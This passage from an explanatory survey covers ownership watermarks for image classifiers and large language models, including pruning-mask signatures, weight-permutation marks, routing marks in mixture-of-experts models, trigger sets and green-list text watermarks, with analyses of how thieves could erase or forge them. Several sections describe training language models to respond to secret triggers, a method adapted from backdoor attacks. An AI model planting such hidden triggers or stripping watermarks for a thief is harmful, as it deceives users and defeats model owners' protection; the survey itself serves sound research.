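| None | 91.37% | readable | 72.35% | readable |
| 5% | 91.25% | readable | 72.27% | readable |
| 10% | 90.72% | readable | 71.42% | garbled |
| 20% | 88.03% | readable with a repair tool | 69.51% | no reading given |

The ResNet-20 results support their case. The code was still legible after the thief had lost more than three points of accuracy, although recovering the string by then required a QR repair tool. Removing weights at random did far more harm than removing the smallest ones, and removing 5% at random cut accuracy to 60.87%.

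The ResNet-18 results don't support this claim. Removing 10% of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.93 points, and the string came out as "simçi@5re" even with the repair tool. The pruned network was 1.02 points below the original full network, almost exactly the paper's limit for a ticket that still matches. A thief could reasonably accept that loss. ResNet-18 probably differs from ResNet-20 because it keeps so few weights. If the surviving weights were spread evenly, a surviving kernel would hold about two on average in ResNet-20 but barely more than one in ResNet-18, so removing a single weight would often flip a square.

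The garbled string is stronger evidence than it looks. Four of its nine characters are correct, and at eight bits per character it differs from "signature" in 10 of 72 bits, a bit error rate of 14%. If each bit from an unrelated model were a coin toss, a match this close would occur about once in seven billion tries. That assumption is less safe here than in the 2017 method, because no random key scrambles the reading and the grid of an unrelated pruned network may be mostly ones or mostly zeros. Even so, a verifier would do better to count matching squares than to check whether a QR reader can read the code, because the reader's error correction hides small amounts of damage and fails completely when there is too much.

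The accuracy figures were also measured immediately after pruning. Engineers normally fine-tune a pruned network to recover accuracy, but the paper reports no such step. A thief with some training data would probably lose less accuracy than the table suggests.

### Filling in removed weights

A thief can also replace some of the zeros with nonzero values. Chen and colleagues call this an add-on attack and simulate it by putting random values into randomly chosen positions that pruning had set to zero.

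| Removed positions filled in | Test accuracy of ResNet-20 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.53% | readable |
| 0.5% | 91.04% | readable |
| 2% | 86.64% | unreadable |
| 5% | 79.49% | unreadable |
| 10% | 71.06% | unreadable |

At a rate of 1%, accuracy was 90.23%, which is 1.3 points below the starting level and outside the one-point tolerance. The paper concludes that the thief ruins the model before reaching the signature.

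The code fails early because one added weight turns a 0 into a 1, while a 1 becomes a 0 only when a kernel loses all its weights. When the thief fills 2% of the empty positions, an empty kernel of nine weights has a 17% chance of gaining at least one. Since about half the code's squares are zeros, about 8% of all squares are then wrong. QR codes correct errors in blocks of eight squares, and one wrong square spoils its block, so about half the blocks are bad, well beyond the 30% that the strongest error-correction setting can repair. If the thief fills 0.5% of the empty positions, only about 16% of the blocks are bad.

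As a defence, Chen and colleagues suggest deleting every weight below a threshold before reading the signature. The owner knows a suitable threshold from the authentic mask. The deletion removes tiny additions, so the thief has to add values as large as the real weights, which disturbs the predictions much more.

This works as long as the thief doesn't retrain the network after adding the weights. The paper reports no retraining after an add-on attack, though a thief would naturally try it next. The closest evidence on what retraining might achieve comes from the key-mask experiments described above. In those experiments, networks trained with random extra connections recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on ImageNet and about three quarters on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, although ResNet-50 gained nothing on the smaller datasets. Frankle and Carbin also mention earlier work that restored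 pruned connections to give a network more capacity. After retraining, the added weights would function like the rest, and no threshold would separate them.

The same gap affects the test against a thief who knows exactly where the code is and overwrites it with a different one. This attack cut ResNet-20's accuracy from 91.37% to 57.00%, and Chen and colleagues call it infeasible. But the owner did almost the same thing to embed the signature, overwriting a region of the mask with a foreign pattern and then training, and accuracy fell by 0.29 points. The thief starts from finished weights rather than early ones and may have less data, but one round of training takes a small fraction of the computation the owner used to find the ticket.

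A thief who knows the region can make the code unreadable, without forging a new one, by adding one weight to each empty kernel. A code of 21 by 21 squares takes fewer than 441 additions, less than 1% of the roughly 52,000 weights the ResNet-20 ticket keeps. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping the layer and the starting position secret.

Secrecy doesn't protect against a shuffle of the incoming channels, which also scrambles the 2017 signature. The QR code is even more fragile because its grid has a row for each filter, so shuffling the marked layer's own filters also moves the squares. In the small example, swapping filters 1 and 2 changes the corner to 010, 101 and 111, which makes six of the nine squares wrong. Yan and colleagues made the code unreadable by adding about 1% dummy neurons. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang,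 Yu and colleagues (2026) later reversed that kind of damage.

### Counting channels instead

Zhao and colleagues store the message in how many whole channels they remove from each layer, rather than in which weights are zero. Fine-tuning can't bring the removed channels back because they no longer exist in the file, and the order of the remaining channels doesn't matter.

The owner cuts the message into segments of l bits and uses a secret key to assign each segment to a layer. Pruning rates must fall within a chosen range, from 0 to 70% in their experiments, which the owner divides into 2ˡ equal strips of width Δ. If d is the segment read as a number, the owner prunes the layer at the middle of strip d:

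p = p_min + (d + 0.5)Δ, where Δ = (p_max − p_min) / 2ˡ

With two bits per layer there are four strips, each 17.5 percentage points wide. The segment 10 is binary for 2, so the pruning rate is the middle of strip 2, counting from 0, which is 2.5 × 17.5% = 43.75%. In a layer with 64 channels, the owner removes the 28 least important and keeps 36. To read the segment, the verifier finds that 28 of the 64 channels are missing, divides 43.75% by 17.5% to get 2.5, and rounds down to 2, which is 10 in binary.

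Capacity depends on the number of layers. VGG-19, with 16 convolutional layers, holds 16 bits at one bit per layer and 48 at three, while the 162 usable layers of ResNet-164 hold up to 486. Accuracy falls as the owner marks more layers, but storing more bits in each layer doesn't lower it further, because the average pruning rate is 35% however finely the owner divides the range of pruning rates.

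When Zhao and colleagues marked every layer and then fine-tuned for 20 to 40 passes, VGG-19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within one point of its original 92.70%. Other networks did worse. On CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 fell from 74.59% to between 67.18% and 68.87% with one method of choosing channels, and to between 71.34% and 72.58% with another. These losses come from the pruning, so an owner who wanted a smaller network anyway might accept them, but for other owners they are a significant drawback of the signature.

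Zhao and colleagues say their signature perfectly resists fine-tuning and the pruning of individual weights. That follows from the design, and they ran no attack experiments. The obvious attack is to remove more channels, as the owner did to write the signature. If a thief removes six more from the 64-channel layer, 34 are missing, which raises the rate to 53% and changes the segment to 11. If the thief instead adds six channels that do nothing, the segment changes to 01. The fine-tuning that repaired the owner's pruning should repair the thief's too, at least while the network still has channels to spare. Zhao and colleagues concede that the message survives only while the architecture stays unmodified, that packing more bits into a layer makes it more fragile, and that distillation removes the signature altogether. In their view, a thief with enough data and computing power for distillation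 would do better to train a new model from scratch.

Reading the message also requires the unmarked original, because the pruning rate depends on how many channels the layer originally had. This makes false claims possible. A suspect layer with 36 channels decodes to 10 if the original had 64, 01 if it had 48 and 00 if it had 40. As with the key in the 2017 method, the original is good evidence only if the owner can prove that it is older than the dispute. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a version that doesn't need the original should be possible, but they don't build one.

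### Masks in larger models

Neither method seems to have reached large models. The ticket search scales badly. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists efficiency and scalability among the hypothesis's open problems, and *Find a Winning Sign* (2025) reports that methods based on repeated pruning still struggle beyond small networks and datasets. Fifteen full training runs are impractical for a language model that costs millions to train once.

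Researchers also make sparsity masks for language models in other ways. *MaskLLM* (2024) describes masks for models of 843 million to 15 billion parameters, learned in 2,000 training steps without changing the weights. The masks follow a strict format, such as keeping exactly two of every four neighbouring weights. In a comparison in *MaskPro* (2025), the MaskLLM method needed more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight graphics processors to learn a mask for the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2-7B. The economic reason for protecting a mask therefore still applies, but nobody appears to have published an ownership signature written into a mask of this kind.

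A mask that keeps two weights out of every four would have plenty of room for a signature, since each group of four allows six choices and a model with 7 billion weights has 1.75 billion groups. The robustness argument transfers less well, because it depends on a network that can't lose more weights without failing. A mask that keeps half the weights would leave a thief more room to prune. The sparse versions are also noticeably worse than the full model. On a standard test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, *MaskPro* reports 8.71 for the full LLaMA-2-7B and 13.73 for its own sparse version, the best of those it compares. Anyone able to steal the full model would have little reason to take the sparse one, except to save on running costs.

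Some signatures for language models use the order of the weights instead of the pattern of removed ones. *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) encodes an identifier by rearranging weights, and *TransMark* (Ye, Chen and colleagues) does so by rearranging neurons. Both schemes store the message in the same kind of reordering that scrambles a QR code in the mask.

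## Signatures in large language models

Most signature schemes for image classifiers require training the model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning. This is expensive for a language model with tens of billions of weights, and an owner who wants a different signature in every customer's copy would have to repeat the training for each one. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier schemes had been applied to models of at most about 300 million parameters, a hundredth of the size of the models it aims to mark.

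Copies of a language model also change more after they leave the owner, because users quantise, fine-tune and merge them, then post the results for others to change again. Meta gave LLaMA only to approved researchers, but it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*). A signature for such a model must take little compute to write and must survive changes made by people the owner doesn't know.

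### Marking chosen weights of a quantised model

Quantisation replaces each weight with a whole number of steps. With 4 bits per weight, only the whole numbers from −7 to 7 are available. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1 and a weight of 0.32 becomes 3. Adding a faint signal of 0.01 to that weight doesn't change the stored value, because 0.33 also becomes 3.

Zhang and Koushanfar (2024), in *EmMark*, therefore write each bit by moving one quantised weight up or down by a whole step. Moving a weight from 1 to 2 doubles it, while moving it from 5 to 6 adds only a fifth, so the choice of weights matters. They score every weight and mark only those with low scores:

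S = 0.5 |b / W| + 0.5 |max(A) / (Aᵢ − min(A))|

b is the signature bit, written as +1 or −1, W is the quantised weight, and Aᵢ is the strength of the signal in that weight's channel when the full-precision model runs. The first term favours large weights, which a single step changes least in proportion to their size. The second favours channels with strong signals, where a thief who disturbs many weights will damage the model. The method skips weights at either end of the range because a step could take them out of range. The owner shortlists 50 to 60 times as many weights as there are signature bits, then uses a secret random seed to pick the final positions.

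To read the signature, the owner repeats the scoring on the original model to find the positions, then subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights. A difference of +1 or −1 at a position gives the bit stored there. This requires a reference model and a record of the full-precision model's signals.

Zhang and Koushanfar put signatures in OPT and LLaMA-2 models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters, writing 300 bits per layer at 8-bit precision and 40 at 4-bit. They recovered every bit, and the models' average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) did not change. When they placed the bits at random positions instead, the perplexity of one 4-bit model rose from 14.61 to 27.88. SpecMark, an older scheme for full-precision models, left no readable bits. If each bit read from an unmarked model had an even chance of matching the signature, all 40 bits of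 one layer would match about once in a trillion tries.

The EmMark paper reports that the mark withstood removal and forging attacks, but it leaves out pruning, on the grounds that this breaks a quantised model, and fine-tuning, on the grounds that the usual method adds small extra matrices and leaves the quantised weights alone. A thief could still convert the weights back to higher precision and train all of them. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that after one round of full fine-tuning on medical text, only 44% of the EmMark bits in an OPT model with 125 million parameters were right, which is no better than chance. This was the smallest model in the family, but the result shows that EmMark suits copies that stay quantised and not those that people keep training.

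### Putting the message in the arrangement

Fernandez and colleagues embed a signature without training or quality loss by changing a model's weights in ways that leave its outputs the same. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, allow many such changes. The neurons in a feed-forward layer, which processes each token (a word or part of a word) separately, can swap places if the next matrix changes to match. So can attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. An owner can also multiply one set of weights by some factor and divide the following set by the same factor, or apply the same rotation to the queries and keys, two sets of numbers whose products determine how much weight the layer gives one token when processing another.

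To write a message, the owner prepares 256 random arrangements of each layer's neurons, one for each possible byte (eight bits). To read it, the owner applies all 256 to the original weights and picks the arrangement whose result is closest to the suspect model's weights. Suppose a layer has four neurons with one weight each, 0.9, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, and the owner uses four arrangements to store two bits. A customer receives the arrangement for 10, which orders the weights as −0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, then fine-tunes the model and leaks it with the weights −0.3, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The arrangement for 10 is the closest match, so the owner reads 10.

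| Message | Order of neurons | Original weights in that order | Squared distance from the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, −0.4 | 0.53 |
| 01 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | −0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | −0.4, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.3, −0.4, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.33 |

The third arrangement is by far the closest, so the message is 10. Fine-tuning would have to move the weights a long way to make a different arrangement fit better.

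Fernandez and colleagues stored 64 bytes in LLaMA-7B by reordering alone. They recovered all of them after fine-tuning the model for three passes and after setting half its weights to zero. After quantising the weights to 3 bits, they recovered 72% of the bytes by reading 100 rows per matrix, and all of them with a full reading, which takes about 20 minutes. Reordering a 70-billion-parameter model took 37 seconds without a graphics processor. Rounding errors changed the outputs slightly, and when they combined all the kinds of change, 1.8% of predicted tokens differed from the original model's.

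The researchers calculated that chance would produce eight matching bytes out of 64 roughly once in 100 million tries. They did not try reading a signature from unrelated models, and they fine-tuned only one marked copy. The larger weakness is that a recipient who knows the method can rearrange the model again, also without harming it. The owner would still recognise the model but could no longer tell who had leaked it.

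*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which the owner writes the mark into the product of the query and key matrices. This product stays the same when someone rearranges the matrices, and the detector restores the order of shuffled weights before reading the mark.

### Anchoring the mark in what the model computes

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, read the signature from the model's internal values, as DeepSigns did for image classifiers. They feed in a text and record the numbers that a middle layer computes for the last token, of which there are 4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B. They then look for directions in this space that matter to the model's predictions but barely move when somebody compresses the model. Each direction u gets a score:

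λ = uᵀFu / uᵀCu

F measures how strongly a small shift along u affects the model's loss, and C measures how far simulated compression moves the numbers along u. The simulation squeezes the numbers into fewer dimensions, adds noise or drops a tenth of them. A direction's score is its F value divided by its C value, so a direction with values of 8 and 2 scores 4, while one with values of 8 and 16 scores 0.5. Ding and colleagues discard directions that score above 60% of the maximum, because changing them harms the model, and those below 0.01%, because a thief could easily erase them. They keep between 8 and 64 of the rest.

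The owner's key assigns a secret vector within these directions to each bit. A short fine-tuning run pushes the model's internal values for a set of challenge texts to the positive or negative side of each vector by a fixed margin. A penalty also keeps the values close to the original model's. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the whole process took 31 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 18 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. To verify a suspect model, the owner runs the challenge texts through it, averages the results for each vector and reads the signs.

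The table gives perplexity before and after marking, and the share of bits that were correct after four kinds of change. The light fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

| Model | Perplexity | Light fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantisation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.30 → 5.91 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 87.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 5.83 → 6.20 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
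| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.35 → 7.24 | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.68 → 17.25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 59.52 → 77.31 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages move in steps of one eighth, which fits an eight-bit message. With so few bits, 62.5% is weak evidence, because random guessing gets at least five of eight bits right 36% of the time. Ding and colleagues therefore rely on a detection score that also measures how far each value lies on the correct side. Mistral-7B's score was 3.84, above the 3.47 needed for a false-positive rate of one in a million. After distillation, the score fell to 3.23, which passes at one in 10,000 but not at one in a million.

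Those rates assume that scores from unmarked models follow a bell curve, which other results make doubtful. For the two LLaMA models, the paper's measure of how well the score separates marked from unmarked cases was about 0.9. An unmarked case therefore outscored a marked one about one time in ten, which is hard to reconcile with one false alarm in a million.

The threat model for the distillation result also covers only a thief who preserves the model's internal representations. Ding and colleagues say their guarantees don't extend to a new model that can form different representations. They didn't test reordering the hidden units, which would scramble the list of numbers that the owner reads. The message can't be much longer than 16 bits either, since perplexity rose above 150 when they tried 32 or 64.

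In their comparison, they measured a perplexity of 416 for LLaMA-2-7B with an EmMark signature, although Zhang and Koushanfar had found that the signature didn't change perplexity. But the marked model scored 65.8% on a common-sense test, almost the same as the unmarked model's 66.4%. The high perplexity may come from the way they applied EmMark, so it isn't good evidence that EmMark harms models.

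### Owner, contributor and recipient

A signature that is the same in every copy shows whose model it is, but not who leaked it. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked model miqu-1-70b was watermarked, but he didn't describe the mark or say whether it helped identify the customer it leaked from.

Several developers may fine-tune and republish an open model in turn, and each may want credit. LineageMark lets every contributor add a signature without retraining. The contributor's key selects weights and gives each a coefficient of +1 or −1, and the sign of the weighted sum is the bit, much as in the 2017 method. To raise a sum from −0.1 to 0.5, for example, the contributor can change each of 600 weights by 0.001. The contributor edits only important and stable weights, chosen with an analysis like the one in Functional Subspace Watermarking, and repeats each part of the message in several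 matrices. Extraction requires no reference model, and matrices whose sums lie far from zero count for more.

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They wrote a 32-bit signature into each model, then put it through three rounds of full fine-tuning on medical, legal or mathematical text, adding a new signature after each round. All four signatures stayed fully readable. In the largest model, they also survived five kinds of light fine-tuning, 8-bit quantisation and the random removal of 40% of the weights. At least 29 of the 32 bits in each signature were correct at 4-bit precision, and at least 27 were correct after the removal of 60% of the weights. Fine-tuning at a very high learning rate reduced the share of correct bits to 78%.

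They also tested for false claims by trying 50 wrong keys against each of the four signatures and accepting a claim when 24 of the 32 bits matched. One of the 200 attempts passed. With ELLMark, another scheme for language models, 176 of 200 passed. In a smaller comparison, wrong EmMark keys matched 69% of the bits on average and correct keys 81%, so the coin-toss assumption doesn't hold for EmMark after repeated fine-tuning and marking.

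One false acceptance in 200 is about what chance predicts, since random bits would match at least 24 of 32 bits once in 286 tries. That rate is too high for an open community, because three or four of every 1,000 people who had never touched the model would pass an audit. Requiring 29 correct bits would cut the chance of a false acceptance to about one in 780,000 and still accept every signature from the 4-bit copies.

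LineageMark has not been shown to work outside the OPT family. The tests also didn't cover merging or reordering the weights, and reordering would make the key point to the wrong positions. A match doesn't prove that the signer contributed anything useful to the model, because writing a signature takes under a minute once the signer has chosen the weights. Matches also don't show the order in which signatures were added.

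### Marks in the routing of a mixture-of-experts model

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain dozens of parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. A thief can delete rarely used experts, and any signature stored in them, with little harm to the model. PathMark and PPMoE avoid this by marking the routing.

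In *PathMark*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a mixture-of-experts model so that a secret trigger, such as an odd string of symbols at the start of the input, sends the tokens through chosen experts. They choose two experts in each of the last six expert layers, and use a second training term to keep the routing of ordinary text unchanged. To verify a suspect model, the owner enters the trigger and measures the share of tokens that reach at least one chosen expert in each marked layer. The signature is confirmed if these shares average 80% or more.

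On four models, including Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases. In one comparison, the marked model gave the chosen experts 95.5% of the routing probability, against 6.4% for the unmarked one. Detection was 100% after 4-bit quantisation and about 95% after 30 passes of fine-tuning. Removing the least-used half of the experts left detection at 90% but nearly doubled the model's perplexity. Gao and colleagues put the chance of a false match below one in 10⁵¹, but they treat 100 routing decisions as independent, which they probably aren't because all the tokens follow the same trigger.

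PathMark can put several marks in one model, but they interfere with each other. With 16 marks, one owner's trigger activated another owner's path 26% of the time, so Gao and colleagues recommend no more than five to eight. An attacker who added a second mark couldn't erase the first, and after ten passes both were almost perfectly readable. Gao and colleagues consider this enough to establish prior ownership, but the routing doesn't show which mark came first.

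PathMark needs a separate fine-tuning run for each mark, so it is a poor fit for an owner with thousands of customers. Liu, Shin and Wang designed PPMoE for that case. Each customer gets a code of 16 symbols with four possible values each, which allows 4.3 billion codes. The owner trains 64 small LoRA add-ons once, one for every value at every position, and merges the 16 that match a customer's code into that customer's copy. Each position has its own secret trigger, and the add-on for a given value makes that trigger activate a particular expert. Training the add-ons took 1.3 hours for the smallest model tested, and each new copy took 0.6 seconds.

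The owner can read the code by entering the triggers and recording which experts respond. Alternatively, the owner can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculate how much of each add-on the difference contains. This amount was above 0.9998 for add-ons in the copy and about 0.0001 for the others. A third check uses only the model's outputs and recovered at least 98.8% of the symbols.

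Liu and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. Both white-box readings recovered every symbol from 50 copies of each model, and the owner could identify every customer in a pool of 10,000. In the black-box check, none of the unmarked base models produced a false match. After a quarter of the experts were removed, the routing reading recovered only 69% to 77% of the symbols, but the weight reading still recovered all of them. The fine-tuning attack was mild, with 300 steps of two examples each and the experts frozen. Marking can noticeably reduce a model's performance. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on reading comprehension fell from 45.7% to 38.3%.

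They also simulated customers who average their copies to blur the codes. If two of five copies contain an add-on, the average contains about 40% of it, and the owner can work out which customers' codes would produce that mixture. With the default code, the owner could always name at least one culprit in groups of up to 30 among 100 customers, but only in groups of up to five among 10,000. The paper's headline figure of 100 colluders comes from codes with more add-ons and a pool of exactly 100 customers, all of them guilty, so any accusation would be correct. For a large business, the more useful result is from the code with the most add-ons, 192, which traced groups of up to 20 among 10,000 customers.

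PPMoE also depends on the owner keeping the unmarked base model secret, because a customer who obtained it could use it instead of the marked version. The scheme therefore suits companies that license private models and is of little use for models whose original weights are public.

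## Marks that are checked from a model's outputs

A company that runs a stolen model on its own servers usually sells access only to the model's outputs, so the owner has to check those first. Two kinds of output watermark support different claims. A trigger set is a list of secret inputs with prearranged answers, and a service that gives those answers is probably running the owner's model. A generated-content watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text or images, and finding it in a text or image is evidence that the owner's model produced it.

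Watermarked text doesn't show that anyone copied a model. If a student hands in an essay with a chatbot's watermark in it, the student probably used the chatbot, perhaps on a paid subscription. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats text watermarking and proof of ownership as separate problems. A trigger check can also mislead, because a service that quietly forwards its customers' questions to the owner's official service will pass without holding any stolen weights.

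### Trigger sets for image classifiers

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) adapts the backdoor attack to mark ownership. In such an attack, somebody trains a network to give a chosen wrong answer to certain inputs and to behave normally otherwise. An owner's mark can use the same spare capacity that makes room for a backdoor.

In one experiment, researchers collected 100 abstract pictures that belonged to none of the network's categories and gave each a random label, such as "automobile". They added two of these pictures to every training batch, the small group of examples a network learns from at each step. To check a suspect service, the owner sends it the pictures and counts how many answers match the assigned labels.

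| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Triggers matched | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Triggers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 93.42% | 7 of 100 | 74.01% | 1 of 100 |
| Marked while training from scratch | 93.81% | 100 of 100 | 73.67% | 100 of 100 |
| Marked after training | 93.65% | 100 of 100 | 73.62% | 100 of 100 |

The unmarked networks did about as well as chance, which predicts 10 matches with ten categories and 1 match with a hundred. Because the owner draws each label at random, an unrelated ten-class model has one chance in ten of matching it, whatever the picture looks like to that model. The chance of exactly k matches among 100 pictures is

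P(k) = C(100,k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

The chance that an unrelated model matches exactly 90 of the 100 answers is C(100,90) × 0.1⁹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.73 × 10¹³ × 10⁻⁹⁰ × 0.349 = 6.0 × 10⁻⁷⁸. Adding the chances of 91 to 100 matches raises it only to 6.1 × 10⁻⁷⁸. An owner could accept far fewer matches, because an unrelated model would reach 28 only about once in three million tries. A thief who erased 70 of the 100 answers would therefore still leave enough evidence.

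As with the 2017 key, the calculation holds only if the owner fixed the pictures and labels before seeing the suspect model. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a sealed, time-stamped record of the trigger set in advance.

It also depends on the random labels, which some early designs lacked. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) discusses one such design, which trains the network to correctly classify pictures that have been slightly altered to fool it. Engineers often train networks this way to make them harder to fool, so a model that was never copied could also pass the check.

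### Secret prompts with prearranged replies

A language model can reply with any text, so its owner chooses secret prompts and a reply to each. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) counts a suspect model as marked if its output for a secret prompt begins with the chosen reply. The thief has all the weights but lets others use the model only through a text service. The thief may know that a mark exists but not what it is, and may fine-tune or compress the model or block prompts that look abnormal.

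Owners have trouble finding good prompt-reply pairs. Training a model to answer a prompt made of random tokens hardly affects its ordinary work, but a thief can filter out such prompts. An ordinary English prompt gets past the filter, but training the model to answer it with a random word does more damage. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) found that models lost a lot of performance once they carried more than 256 pairs of this kind.

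One method trains the model to give replies that are sensible but uncommon. To choose a reply, the owner uses the unmarked model to compute how likely each next word is after the prompt, sets aside the most likely words until they account for at least 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. Suppose the prompt is about a breakfast drink, and the model gives coffee 50%, tea 25%, juice 10%, water 5%, milk 4% and cocoa 2%. The first three total 85%, so the owner picks from water, milk and cocoa, and might train the model to answer "milk". To limit the damage from this training, the owner averages the new weights with the original ones after every step and includes ordinary text generated by the original model in the training data.

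Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, without significantly lowering its scores on a standard set of tests. They then fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. The table shows the results for 1,024 pairs, with English prompts and the same protective measures for both kinds of reply.

| Reply | Test score | Pairs that survived fine-tuning |
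|---|---|---|
| Random word | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Sensible but uncommon word | 61.1 | 77% |

With 8,192 pairs, more than 60% survived. The share falls as the owner adds pairs, but the number of surviving pairs keeps rising.

Each matching reply is weaker evidence than a matching picture label. The owner chooses from only three words, so an unrelated model could match up to a third of the time if it always gave one of them. If the owner tries M prompts and gets m matches, the chance of a false accusation is at most

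exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²).

For 60 matches out of 100, m − M/3 is 26.7 and the bound is about 7 in 10 million. The true risk is probably much lower, because the unmarked model gave the chosen replies an average probability of 1.4%.

### What a query check gains and gives up

The owner can run such a check on any service that takes questions from the public, without a court order or the suspect's cooperation. However, checking uses up triggers, and the watermark changes the model's behaviour to some extent and usually carries less information than a signature in the weights.

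A trigger can stop working once the owner has used it, because the suspect service receives it with the query, and a judge or opponent may see it too. Adi and colleagues point out that anyone who learns the trigger pictures can retrain the model on them, so they rely on a trusted third party, such as a judge. The owner could also plant several trigger sets, up to the number the network can hold, and reveal one per dispute. The paper also sketches a protocol that proves the answers match without revealing the pictures, but it assumes the verifier has the suspect model, so it doesn't help with a remote service.

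Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, a pair becomes public after a single test, which is one of their reasons for planting thousands. An owner with 8,192 pairs who used 100 on each suspect model could check about 80 models.

The service can also change a query before passing it to the model. Namba and Sakuma did this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary pictures and rebuild them. For example, an owner might train the model to label a photograph of a dog as a cat when the word "TEST" is stamped on it. The autoencoder may rebuild this trigger without the stamp, so the model labels it a dog. On four image datasets, no existing method consistently withstood both this attack and changes to the weights. Namba and Sakuma suggested using ordinary training photographs with wrong labels as triggers, since they contain nothing unusual to detect. The drawback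 is that the owner deliberately trains the model to misclassify realistic inputs.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Echoes within the Reasoning* that training a language model on a small set of fixed triggers makes it worse at complex tasks. They place the mark in the model's written reasoning instead of its final answer. Training pushes the internal values at the most influential tokens, which are mainly digits in arithmetic problems, towards a secret set of directions. The verifier looks for the effect in the probabilities the service reports for its most likely next tokens. Many services don't report these probabilities, and Lu and colleagues say their check isn't feasible when a service returns only text.

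Wu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They search for a string of text that, when added to a multiple-choice question, makes the owner's model switch to an answer that had a low probability before. The verifier sends these altered questions to a suspect service and counts how often it gives the same unlikely answer. Fine-tuned or compressed copies should often make the same switch, and more often than unrelated models.

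This is a fingerprint in the older sense, so an owner can use it on a model that has already leaked. Wu and colleagues measured how often a derived model scored higher than an unrelated one. The average over four model families was 98.61%. Three families were at 100%, so the fourth must have been at about 94.4%, with an unrelated model scoring higher about one time in 18. Because the target answers aren't random, the owner can't calculate the chance of a false match in advance and has to estimate it from tests on unrelated models.

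Query checks usually return less information than a signature in the weights. Reading the 2017 signature once yields 256 bits, while the check by Adi and colleagues only shows whether the service runs the marked model. To find out which customer leaked a copy, the owner has to put different triggers in different copies. Customers who pool their copies can then compare the answers and refuse to answer any question on which the copies disagree.

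Nasery and colleagues counter this by assigning each pair to a random selection of copies, so that any group of colluding customers will have some pairs in common. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluders, the owner almost always identified at least one colluder when there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 in each copy. Large groups are unlikely, because running every question through even three models triples the computation per answer.

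### Counting green words

At each step, a language model calculates a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A separate program, the sampler, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adds the mark at this stage.

The sampler feeds the previous word into a random number generator that follows a secret rule, and the generator uses it to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The sampler adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green word before drawing the next word.

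A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. The bonus has much less effect when one word is the obvious choice. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" but is red, and all other words are green, its probability falls only to 93%.

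The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the rule to rebuild the lists for each word of a text and counts the green words. If the text has T words, G of them green, and green lists make up a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In a 200-word text with half the vocabulary green at each step, a writer who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. If the detector counts 160 green words, then z = 60 / 7.07 = 8.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which here means at least 129 green words. About one in 30,000 unmarked texts should reach that.

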